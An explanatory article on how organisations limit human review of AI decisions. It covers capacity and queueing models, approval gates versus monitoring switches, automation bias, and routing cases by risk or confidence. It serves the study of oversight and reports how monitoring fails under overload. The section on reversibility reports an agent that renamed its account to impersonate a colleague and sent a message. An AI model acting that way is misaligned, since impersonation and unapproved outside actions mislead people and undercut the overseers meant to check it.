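# Limits on human review of AI decisions: how they are set and whether reviewers still catch errors

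## What does it mean to limit human review of an AI system?

Insurers, hospitals, banks and public agencies use AI systems to make or propose decisions about people, such as whether to pay a claim, which scan needs urgent attention, or who qualifies for a benefit. These systems make mistakes, and a common safeguard is human review, in which a person examines the system's decision or proposed action and has some power to change it. Because a system can produce decisions much faster than anyone can read them, organisations rarely have enough staff to examine every one properly. So they limit review, sometimes through written rules and sometimes just through the number of people they hire.

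Regulators and researchers more often use the somewhat broader term "human oversight". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a reviewer who approves everything provides no effective oversight.

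### Scope, frequency, depth and authority

An organisation can limit review in four ways. One is to narrow its scope, the set of decisions it asks a person to review. An insurer might have its staff review every refusal but no approvals, or only claims above a certain sum.

Frequency is the share of decisions that people review, or the interval between reviews. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends that auditors sample decision logs at a defined rate and gives 10 percent as an example.

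Depth is the time and information a reviewer has for each decision. The amount needed depends on the question. As the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. The checklist protects depth indirectly by capping the workload for each shift and barring people on oversight duty from doing other work at the same time.

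Authority covers whether the reviewer may approve, change or refuse a decision, stop the system, or reverse an action it has already taken. The EDPS wants job descriptions to explicitly state the power to override, and wants operators to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. EU law also sets minimum powers for some systems. But reviewers can't always use the authority they have on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers were formally allowed to override the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

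These limits affect one another. If an organisation widens the scope of review without hiring more reviewers, its reviewers have less time for each case. Reviewers who have plenty of time but no authority to change decisions may find errors they cannot correct.

### Ten reviewers and 10,000 claims

A hypothetical insurer illustrates the trade-off. Its AI system decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 10 of them wrong. Its ten reviewers each have 420 working minutes a day, or 4,200 in total. Checking a claim properly takes six minutes, because the reviewer has to open the file, read the policy and compare the two. At that depth, the team can review 700 claims a day, or 7 percent, and the other 9,300 take effect without human review.

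The manager could insist that a person see every claim. Each reviewer would then have 1,000 claims a day and about 25 seconds for each. There are also arrangements in between:

| Claims reviewed per day | Share of all claims | Time for each claim | Wrong claims that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7% | 6 minutes | 0.7 |
| 2,100 | 21% | 2 minutes | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 50% | about 50 seconds | 5 |
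| 10,000 | 100% | about 25 seconds | 10 |

The last column gives daily averages and assumes that the insurer picks claims at random. Picking the risky ones would improve the figures, if someone can tell which they are. Reviewing some claims carefully and the rest quickly doesn't solve the problem either, because if the team spends six minutes on each of 400 claims, it has 1,800 minutes left for the other 9,600, or about 11 seconds each.

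In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more material than they can check, Naito (2026) argues that once the work exceeds the reviewers' time, either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. Both make errors less likely to be caught. With fixed staff and hours, the insurer can only choose how to balance the number of outputs it reviews against the thoroughness of each review.

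The better choice depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer identifies as wrong. If a six-minute check has a catch rate of 90 percent, the team catches 0.63 wrong claims a day on average. A 25-second glance at every claim would catch more even with a catch rate of only 7 percent, because reviewers would see all ten wrong claims.

Hurried reviewers also raise false alarms, which weakens the apparent case for the glance. A false alarm is a correct decision that someone flags as wrong or escalates as risky. If reviewers wrongly flag just 1 percent of the 9,990 correct claims, they raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch at most ten real errors. Giving each flagged claim a proper six-minute check would take about 600 minutes, a seventh of the team's day, and the insurer has already used that time for glancing.

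A reviewer with 25 seconds may not be checking at all. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the reasons why human supervision of AI agents fails. People accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Only empirical studies can show how far the catch rate falls under such conditions.

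### Approving, watching and auditing

The insurer must also decide when its reviewers get involved. They can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, or audit decisions afterwards.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approving to a gate and watching to a switch. With a gate, nothing happens until a person acts, so an insurer pays no claim without a reviewer's signature. With a switch, the system pays claims by default, and a person can interrupt it. Researchers call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", though they use the phrases loosely. A small change in a rule can turn one into the other. For example, a gate becomes a switch if the system no longer waits for approval but proceeds unless a person objects within thirty seconds.

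In an audit, the reviewer reads the logs a day or a week later. This is too late to stop the logged decisions, but the reviewer can have the system adjusted or retrained. Baum and Laux distinguish auditing from live supervision by whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however much time has passed. If the insurer holds a night's decisions and releases them only after a morning review, that review counts as live supervision with a delay.

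The three arrangements fail in different ways when reviewers are overloaded. At a gate, unread claims pile up and customers wait, so management soon hears about it. It is then tempting to clear the queue by approving claims faster. With a switch, no queue forms. The overloaded watcher misses things while the system keeps running, and everything looks normal from outside. An audit backlog is even less noticeable, because the decisions in it have already taken effect.

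A gate guarantees that a person acts on each decision, but that person may approve it without thinking, so a gate isn't necessarily the safest choice. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is not overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared watcher may protect people better. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

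People can also influence a system before it runs, by setting what it may do. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car, which might ask the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate) but choose its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for either, so a person can only adjust its sensitivity in advance. Software agents are also moving toward controls that are set in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces the user's approval of each action by the company's programming agent, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones.

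Large organisations usually need more than one of these arrangements, and different people to run them. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer looks for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The radiologist can protect the individual patient but may never notice a pattern of errors, which the designer usually sees only after some patients have had the wrong report.

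### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) sort these arrangements by what they can achieve. They use "control" for operational measures that take effect before or while a system runs, such as programmed limits, required approvals and a person who can shut the system down. "Oversight", in their narrower sense, covers policy, governance and checks after the fact. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects them, repairs the damage or gives managers a reason to prevent the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only through a control. For example, a test that exposes a fault before launch helps only if someone can then fix or block it.

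Control requires either limits that someone can define in advance or a person who can judge each case as it arises. Defined limits work well for a fuel injector, whose engineers know every situation it will meet, but less well when the context keeps changing. A person judging live cases needs to understand the system and its outputs, and to have enough time to understand the situation and react before harm occurs.

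Manheim and Homewood regard the ability to detect failures as indispensable to oversight. An auditor who can't recognise a wrong decision in the log won't find it by reading more logs. If the aim is to put things right, the failure must also be reversible, or at least repairable at an acceptable cost. Banks can let some fraud through because they can often reverse the transaction in time. Similarly, the invented insurer can correct a €200 underpayment the following week. But if it wrongly refuses to pay for an urgent operation, an audit may protect the next patient yet come too late for this one.

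The line between oversight and control is less clear than their definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood count real-time human monitoring as "active oversight", but they also list real-time human action under control. They discuss a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which can be described as a machine with outside oversight or as a single system with built-in control. They leave that choice to management and ask it to document what the inspector is supposed to achieve and how.

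Their rough measure of performance, which multiplies coverage by detection by remediation, is more useful here than the labels. The insurer's six-minute reviews cover 7 percent of claims. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in those claims, as assumed, and the company corrects every error they catch, 6.3 percent of wrong claims are corrected and the other 93.7 percent stand. If the company can correct only half of the errors caught, about 3 percent are corrected.

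### The task that automation leaves behind

All of this assumes that a person can check a machine that is nearly always right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

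People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

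Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and handling a failure is likely to take more skill than normal operation. An operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it, but someone reacting to a sudden fault doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator can't retrace its steps in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". If a person must monitor the details, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even where that is technically less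 efficient.

The half-hour figure may not apply to insurance claims, because a reviewer with a file open is doing something more active than watching a dial. A reviewer who has six minutes with the policy document can also find independent grounds for disagreeing with the machine, whereas one who has 25 seconds can probably judge only whether the decision looks acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is returning with AI agents, which produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

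The rarity of problems does carry over. Each of the insurer's reviewers checks 70 claims a day, spending six minutes on each. With one claim in a thousand wrong, a reviewer encounters an error about once every 14 working days. If the insurer improved its system until only one claim in 10,000 was wrong, that would fall to about once every 143 working days. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might require the greatest investment in training because they seldom need a person.

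## How much can a team of reviewers handle?

The insurer's limit of 700 careful reviews a day is one case of a general condition, which Naito writes as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. V × L is the supervisory load and C is the capacity. A proper check of all 10,000 claims would create a load of 60,000 minutes, more than 14 times the team's 4,200.

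When the load exceeds capacity, more errors escape, but the organisation may not notice. Suppose the insurer's business doubles to 20,000 claims a day. Its AI system still gets one claim in a thousand wrong, and the same ten people review 700 claims a day in total, spending six minutes on each. They still catch an average of 0.63 errors a day, but the number they miss rises from about 9.4 a day to 19.4. A manager who counts only the caught errors sees no change. Naito makes the same point about institutions generally, arguing that they respond to the errors they detect, which make up a shrinking share of the total.

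### Why a team needs spare time

If decisions have to wait for a reviewer, utilisation, which is the load divided by capacity, has to stay some way below 100 percent. The condition that load stays within capacity compares totals for a whole day, but claims arrive at uneven intervals. If three reach a reviewer together, two of them wait. If none arrives for half an hour, the reviewer sits idle and can't save that time for the next rush.

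How far below depends on how long a decision can wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a theoretical study of teams that check AI output, use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before a person starts on a task:

W = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is utilisation, m is the average time for one review, and c² is the variance of review times divided by m², which measures how much review times vary relative to their average. It is 0 if every review takes exactly six minutes, and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average.

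The first factor lengthens the wait most, rising from 1 at 50 percent utilisation to 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. The table shows the wait the formula gives for one of the insurer's reviewers, with six-minute reviews and c² = 1, and the wait for a team of ten who share one queue.

| Utilisation | Claims per reviewer per day | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten reviewers sharing a queue |
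|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 14 minutes | under 1 minute |
| 90% | 63 | 54 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 95% | about 67 | 114 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | about 69 | almost 10 hours | 58 minutes |

Raising one reviewer's utilisation from 90 to 95 percent gains about four claims a day and more than doubles the wait. A shared queue helps a great deal, because a claim waits only when all ten people are busy. The insurer loses that advantage if it assigns each claim to a named reviewer. (The last column comes from the standard formula for several servers and assumes a particular spread of review times, the exponential distribution, for which c² is 1.)

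These are long-run averages for claims that arrive independently of one another at a steady rate. Waits are longer when claims arrive in bursts. A common approximation replaces the 1 in (1+c²)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4 instead of 1, the average wait for the lone reviewer at 90 percent utilisation rises from 54 minutes to 135. An audit, by contrast, can run close to full utilisation because nobody is waiting for the result. The insurer can line up 700 logged claims in the morning and let the team work through them.

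An organisation that runs its own AI agents can also slow the agents down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and each level of risk. If the load exceeds that limit, the system has to add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

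### When a faster draft lengthens the queue

Managers often introduce AI to relieve an overloaded team. Bartolucci and Vivo ask when this works. They compare two ways of handling a task: a person does all of it, or an AI system writes a draft at almost no human cost and a person checks it. In their model, r hours of checking leave this probability of a missed error:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

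An unchecked draft is wrong with probability p₀, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Some errors survive any amount of checking, and p∞ is their share. Each minute of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors that checking can find, so the first minutes remove the most errors.

Under this curve, the insurer would catch more errors by checking every claim quickly than by checking a few carefully. If checking can find every error and six minutes catch 90 percent of them, a 25-second look catches 15 percent. Quick checks of all 10,000 claims would then catch 1.5 errors a day, against 0.63 from careful review of 700. But this result depends on checking being effective from the first second. A reviewer who needs two minutes to open the file and find the right clause will catch very little in 25 seconds. The curve also leaves out false alarms. Bartolucci and Vivo chose it because its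 shape was plausible and did not fit it to data on reviewers.

Missed errors matter to the queue because some of them come back. A customer complains, or an auditor finds the mistake, and the same team has to put it right. The total human time for an AI-assisted task is therefore

T = r + M × R

where M is 1 if an error escapes and returns as extra work and 0 if not, and R is the time that the extra work takes.

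In one of their examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 percent of the drafts contain an error that the check misses, and fixing one takes another two hours and twenty minutes on average. The mean time per task still falls from 60 minutes to 51. But the times for AI-assisted tasks vary much more, with c² of 1.25 against 0.10 for manual tasks, and more variation means a longer wait under the waiting-time formula.

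AI assistance shortens the average wait only if

(1+cₐ²)/(1+cₕ²) < (τₕ/τₐ)² × (1−ρₐ)/(1−ρₕ)

where τ is the mean human time per task and the subscripts a and h stand for AI-assisted and fully human work. The left side is the loss of predictability. The right side is the amount that the team can absorb, which grows with the time saved per task and with how close the team was to overload before.

In the example, adopting AI would raise the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes for a team that was 50 percent utilised beforehand. For a team at 90 percent, it would cut the wait from almost five hours to just over three. The break-even point is 76 percent. Any reduction in the average time per task helps a team close to overload, but a team with plenty of slack gains little from it and is delayed by the occasional long repair.

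If a team has more work than it can do by hand, its queue grows without limit. AI can stop the growth only if checking plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the task manually, and only if enough tasks go through the AI. In the same example, a team with 10 percent more work than it can handle would have to send at least 61 percent of its tasks through the AI. A team with 20 percent too much would still be at 102 percent of capacity even if it sent every task through the AI.

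All of this depends on whether the AI's errors come back to the review team. If the insurer's complaints go to another department, or customers whose claims it wrongly refused give up, the review team records no extra work and the AI appears to save more human time than it does. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore want organisations to follow each task after hand-over and log the time anyone later spends correcting it.

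### Why busy reviewers check less

A real reviewer doesn't give every draft the same time. A vague citation or a missing calculation invites a closer look, and a routine case gets less. Bartolucci and Vivo model this as a choice. Each unit of checking time has a cost θ, because other tasks wait meanwhile. Each escaped error has a cost K. If the reviewer thinks that a draft has a probability π of being wrong, the best checking time is the r that minimises

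θr + Kπ × e^(−κr)

The solution is to check a draft only if π exceeds θ/(κK), and to spend more time on it the further π is above that threshold.

θ isn't constant, though. It rises when a team is congested, because each minute of review delays more tasks. The threshold rises with it, so more drafts pass unread and the reviewer spends less time on the rest. In a worked example, the number of tasks stays the same but risky drafts become more common. Utilisation rises only from 50 to 62 percent, but the threshold rises from 11 to 33 percent. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong now gets no check, and one with an even chance gets 13 minutes instead of 46.

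Bartolucci and Vivo made up these numbers for illustration, and how strongly real reviewers react would have to be measured. The mechanism still differs from automation bias. The reviewer in the model neither trusts the machine too much nor gets tired. Checking less is sensible given the reviewer's incentives, so a course on the dangers of trusting AI wouldn't make the reviewer check more. Fewer tasks or a higher penalty for missed errors would. If managers watch the queue closely but rarely hear about missed errors, reviewers have reason to behave as if K were small, and the threshold rises further.

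Fatigue could add to the problem. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of items. A larger number of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action than when the reviewer was sent about two thirds of all actions. This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in people.

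### When the work grows faster than the team

The calculations so far take the amount of work as given. Naito looks at what happens when it grows. Load grows at a compound rate g in his model, so each year's increase is larger than the last. Capacity grows linearly, because an organisation hires and trains roughly the same number of people every year. If the team starts with s times the capacity it needs and adds a fraction a of its original capacity each year, load overtakes capacity after t years, where

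(1+g)^t = s × (1+at)

The left side always grows to match the right. If ten reviewers are busy half the time, so that s is 2, and the load grows by 30 percent a year, the team reaches its limit after 2.6 years without hiring. Hiring one reviewer a year extends that to 3.9 years.

If the load grows 30 percent a year and there is no further hiring, doubling the team at the start postpones the limit by only 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more. If growth falls from 30 to 15 percent, the time remaining nearly doubles, and if the load stops growing, the team never reaches the limit.

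Reviewers' load can grow because they have more items to review or because each item takes longer. There is better evidence for growth in the number of items. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and about 40 percent a year over the last two. Staff and volunteer moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. Naito cites a sharper jump at the Japan Patent Office, where applications in December 2025 were about 2.7 times those of the month before. The trade press linked that surge to AI-assisted drafting, but a single month's increase is not enough to establish a growth rate.

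Naito has only hypotheses about time per item. Better models might reduce the time reviewers spend judging whether an output is correct. But they wouldn't reduce the work that follows a judgment, such as writing a reasoned rejection, and they might lead people to submit more.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption about capacity. If AI tools let each reviewer handle 30 percent more work every year at the same depth, capacity would compound too, and load would not overtake it. Naito expects such tools to give a limited, one-off gain, because a person who is accountable for the result must still verify what the AI checker did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model in which human capacity to verify limits growth, warns that AI systems that check other AI systems may share their blind spots and so create false confidence. Neither argument rules out continued improvement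 in automated checks. Without such checks, a team would have to grow from ten people to almost 140 in ten years to match load growth of 30 percent a year.

### Pricing and capping what enters review

Since hiring only delays the problem, Naito proposes to limit what enters review at institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. He wants the limit to work without anyone judging the content of submissions, because an AI system would make the kind of errors that review is supposed to catch, and people would use up the time that the limit is meant to protect.

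His design, *Flow-by-Flow*, first estimates the load of each submission by counting features such as the claims, pages and cited references in a patent application. The institution divides each count by the median for past applications in the same field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the median in all three categories would score 8. The institution could weight the categories differently after comparing them with recorded review times.

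The institution also caps the hours its reviewers spend on submissions, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Each submitter gets an allowance, and any submission beyond it, or with a score above a set threshold, must take a slower and more costly route into the queue.

To show that such a route is possible, Naito describes one in which the submitter waits in person at an office that checks identities. The wait might be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold would require 16 hours. He prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to restrain a wealthy company would shut out many other people. But a company can pay employees to wait, and Naito accepts that submitters with a lot at stake will do so. The wait would mainly discourage people who send many submissions that are each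 worth little.

The cap protects reviewers from overload, but it doesn't shorten the queue. If demand keeps growing, either the backlog grows too or the institution has to admit a falling share of submissions. Naito defends the cap by arguing that an overloaded institution rations review anyway, by giving each case less attention, and that people can at least contest an open rule.

Waiting in person places a considerable burden on applicants, especially people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries. Some laws require prompt processing, and applicants could move to a country without such limits. Naito suggests fixing the legal filing date before any waiting begins, capping the wait, exempting urgent proceedings and granting hardship waivers. Even with these measures, he doesn't recommend waiting in person and wants a less burdensome mechanism to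 replace it.

arXiv already has a simpler intake cap. Since 1 October 2026, it has limited how much each person can submit. According to Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the policy, each person can make two submissions a month and have three active at once, with rejected papers counting toward the total. Avasthi objects that human moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, even though AI tools let researchers legitimately produce results faster. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out good practice for authors.

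Naito simulated the full design 100,000 times, drawing growth rates and other quantities from ranges he assumed. In the median run, an institution that only hired more reviewers exceeded its capacity in year 5. With the full design, which includes a limit on submissions and the score, that happened in year 8. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the full design lasted longer than hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. Applicants might well learn faster than that, because rewriting a document to fit a page limit is now a routine task for a language model.

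Nobody has tried the score or measured how well it predicts review time, so the three-year figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Within the model, the limit on submissions has firmer support. If the time per item doesn't grow, such a limit is enough to keep the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years.

Naito restricts the argument to settings where errors do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, a person or organisation answers for the errors, and anyone can submit work for review. The last condition fails in a hospital where a fixed staff reviews AI-assisted diagnoses. The number of scans there depends on the number of patients, which the hospital largely controls, so hiring and better tools may keep up. The invented insurer is closer to the hospital than to a patent office, because its claims depend mostly on how many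 policies it sells. But the hospital and the insurer still have to satisfy V × L ≤ C, and both need spare time because scans and claims arrive irregularly even when their yearly number is stable.

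## Which decisions should go to a person?

If each claim takes six minutes, the insurer's ten reviewers can check 600 claims a day and keep a seventh of their time free for when claims arrive unevenly. The insurer must choose which 600 of its 10,000 claims they see. It can select them by fixed category, by a score that estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong, or by a learned rule that predicts whether a person or the AI system would do better.

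### Fixed categories

A fixed rule sorts decisions into risk tiers according to how harmful an error would be and whether anyone could undo it. An insurer might require a reviewer's approval before it refuses to cover urgent treatment, but pay small claims automatically. Such a rule is easy to explain, and it doesn't rely on the AI system's estimate of its own reliability, so it still works when that estimate is wrong.

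Reversibility is a useful criterion for deciding which of a software agent's actions need a person's approval, because many of them change nothing outside the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed agent runs, notes that a team can reset a test database but can't take back a message. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Of the run's 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything in an outside system. A rule that sent such changes to a person would have required two approvals, both for actions that were mistakes.

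Many organisations use a cruder limit, based on how many steps an agent takes rather than what those steps do. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Tiers have a weakness too, because they reflect how much an error would cost but not how likely it is. If 2,000 claims a day are large enough for mandatory review, checking them all would take almost three times the hours the reviewers work in a day, even if the AI system rarely gets large claims wrong.

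### What one review is worth

A better rule takes both cost and probability into account. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, K the cost of the error, d the catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × K. With review, the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the errors, so the expected loss is p × K × (1 − d), plus c for the review itself. Review therefore pays for itself when

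p × K × d > c

Suppose a wrong claim costs €2,000, reviewers catch half of the errors in the claims they check, and a six-minute check costs €4. One claim in a thousand is wrong, so checking a random claim prevents an average loss of €1, a quarter of the cost of the check. Checking a claim is worthwhile only if its probability of error exceeds 0.4 percent.

The cost of review should include the harm from false alarms. If reviewers wrongly change one in 200 correct decisions, and each such change costs €500, that adds about €2.50 to the cost of each review and raises the break-even probability to 0.65 percent.

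This rule may select more decisions than the team has time for. The insurer should then rank them by

p × K × d ÷ minutes of review

and work down the list until the time runs out. Imagine a hospital bill with a 2 percent chance of a €5,000 error that takes 30 minutes to check, and a dental claim with a 1 percent chance of a €2,000 error that takes four. At a catch rate of 50 percent, checking the hospital bill prevents an expected loss of €50, and checking the dental claim prevents €10. But the dental claim comes first, because it yields €2.50 a minute against €1.67. In half an hour a reviewer could check seven such claims and prevent €70 of losses. (The ranking can be slightly off when a single review takes up much of the remaining time.) The value per minute of the last item on the list also tells the manager whether another reviewer would be worth the salary.

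If all errors are equally harmful and all reviews take equally long, the ranking depends only on p and d. If the catch rate is also constant, the insurer only needs to find the claims most likely to be wrong. A random sample of 600 claims contains 0.6 wrong ones on average, and reviewers who catch half of them catch 0.3 a day. If a risk score places 60 percent of all errors among the 600 claims it selects, the reviewers see six wrong claims and catch three. To catch three a day through random selection, the insurer would have to review 6,000 claims a day, which would take 100 reviewers working at the same pace.

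### Thresholds on confidence

Many organisations estimate p from the AI system's own confidence. They accept a decision automatically if the confidence is above a threshold and escalate it if not. (Breast-screening trials have used AI risk scores in a similar way to allocate radiologists' time.) The share of decisions that end up right is then

R = A × a + (1 − A) × h

where A is the share accepted without review, a is the AI system's accuracy on those decisions, and h is the share of escalated decisions that come out right after review. Two AI systems with the same overall accuracy can have very different values of a, because a depends on whether the threshold separates the right decisions from the wrong ones.

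In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave 16 AI agent systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered with one of four verdicts and a percentage confidence. The researchers used half of the cases to choose the threshold that met a reliability target with the least human review. They then tested that threshold on the other half and accepted it only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound for reliability still met the target.

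OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8 percent of the cases used to set the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 72.5 percent. For a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. In the half of the cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 percent.

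No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would decide 90 percent of them correctly, then calculated how far that figure could fall before a system missed the target. Sonnet 5's threshold would still meet the target if reviewers got 68 percent right, but GPT-5.4's would need about 81 percent. Reviewers' actual accuracy may also depend on the threshold. If the AI system escalates its hardest cases, reviewers may find them hard too. At a catch rate of 25 percent instead of 50, the insurer's reviewers would catch 1.5 errors a day using its risk score, down from 3 but still well above the 0.3 from random selection.

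The study assumed that reviewers get 90 percent of cases right, so no threshold could achieve more than 90 percent overall. When choosing thresholds, the researchers aimed five points above each target to allow for luck in the first half of the cases. A target of 85 percent therefore meant aiming for 90 percent, and every system had to escalate more than 90 percent of its cases to meet it.

A model whose confidence better predicts its errors can still need more human review to meet a particular target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax on 33.9 percent. Many cases share the same stated confidence, so the threshold can be adjusted only in jumps, and the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence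 values across all its cases and met the target only by escalating every case.

### Learning who is more likely to be right

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well the reviewer would do. If a scanned invoice is barely legible, the AI system may be 70 percent likely to get the claim right and the reviewer only 60 percent, so escalating it makes an error more likely. On another claim, the system may be 95 percent likely to be right and a specialist 99 percent. A threshold of 90 percent would escalate the first claim and accept the system's decision on the second, the opposite of what the insurer wants.

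In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, a method that trains a model on past human decisions as well as on the correct answers. In its basic form, the method assigns each case to either the model or a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. The person decides the cases they receive, whereas the reviewers in the earlier examples check decisions the AI system has already made.

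This rule could send every case to the best person on the team if it is applied one case at a time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a method that instead assigns a whole batch of cases at once. A classifier estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent, and a second model estimates the probability that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then searches for the assignments with the most expected correct decisions, within each analyst's daily limit. A case may go to the second-best analyst because the best one is more useful on another case. Training gives more weight to the more expensive kind of error.

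The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1 percent of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them between the classifier and nine simulated analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. It clearly beat an older learning-to-defer method in five of them. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer, it did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance.

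An 8.4 percent saving is modest, and the test was unusual because the classifier decided only about a tenth of the alerts. The researchers set this limit to measure how well DeCCaF matched cases to people. A real company would probably let the classifier decide far more. Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager who compares error rates may misjudge the analyst.

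DeCCaF treats an analyst's ability as constant throughout the day. FALCON, the system described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), instead counts the cases it has already given the person and uses that count when assigning the next one. Every assignment makes the person a little less reliable later, so it can be worth letting the AI system take a moderately hard case now to save the person for a harder one. The researchers trained FALCON by trial and error to maximise accuracy over a sequence of 100 or 200 images, within a limit on the share that went to the person.

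The tests used four image collections: everyday objects, emotions in photographs, slides of colon tissue, and microscope images of collagen fibres. A formula simulated the person, whose accuracy rose briefly during a warm-up period and then fell towards a minimum. On the everyday objects, FALCON's accuracy, averaged over different shares of human work, was 74.0 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the next best method. It led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three collections. When the simulated person tired quickly, FALCON's lead on the everyday objects grew to five percentage points, with 72.4 percent accuracy against 67.4 percent.

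The fatigue curve had some basis in data. In a 1997 mammography study, radiologists' correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still did best when Zhang and colleagues used that curve. But in the simulation, every image was equally hard and tiring, and the reviewer never recovered during breaks. Neither DeCCaF nor FALCON has evidence from real reviewers yet, so the insurer would have to measure how its own staff perform on different claims and at different times of day before expecting similar gains.

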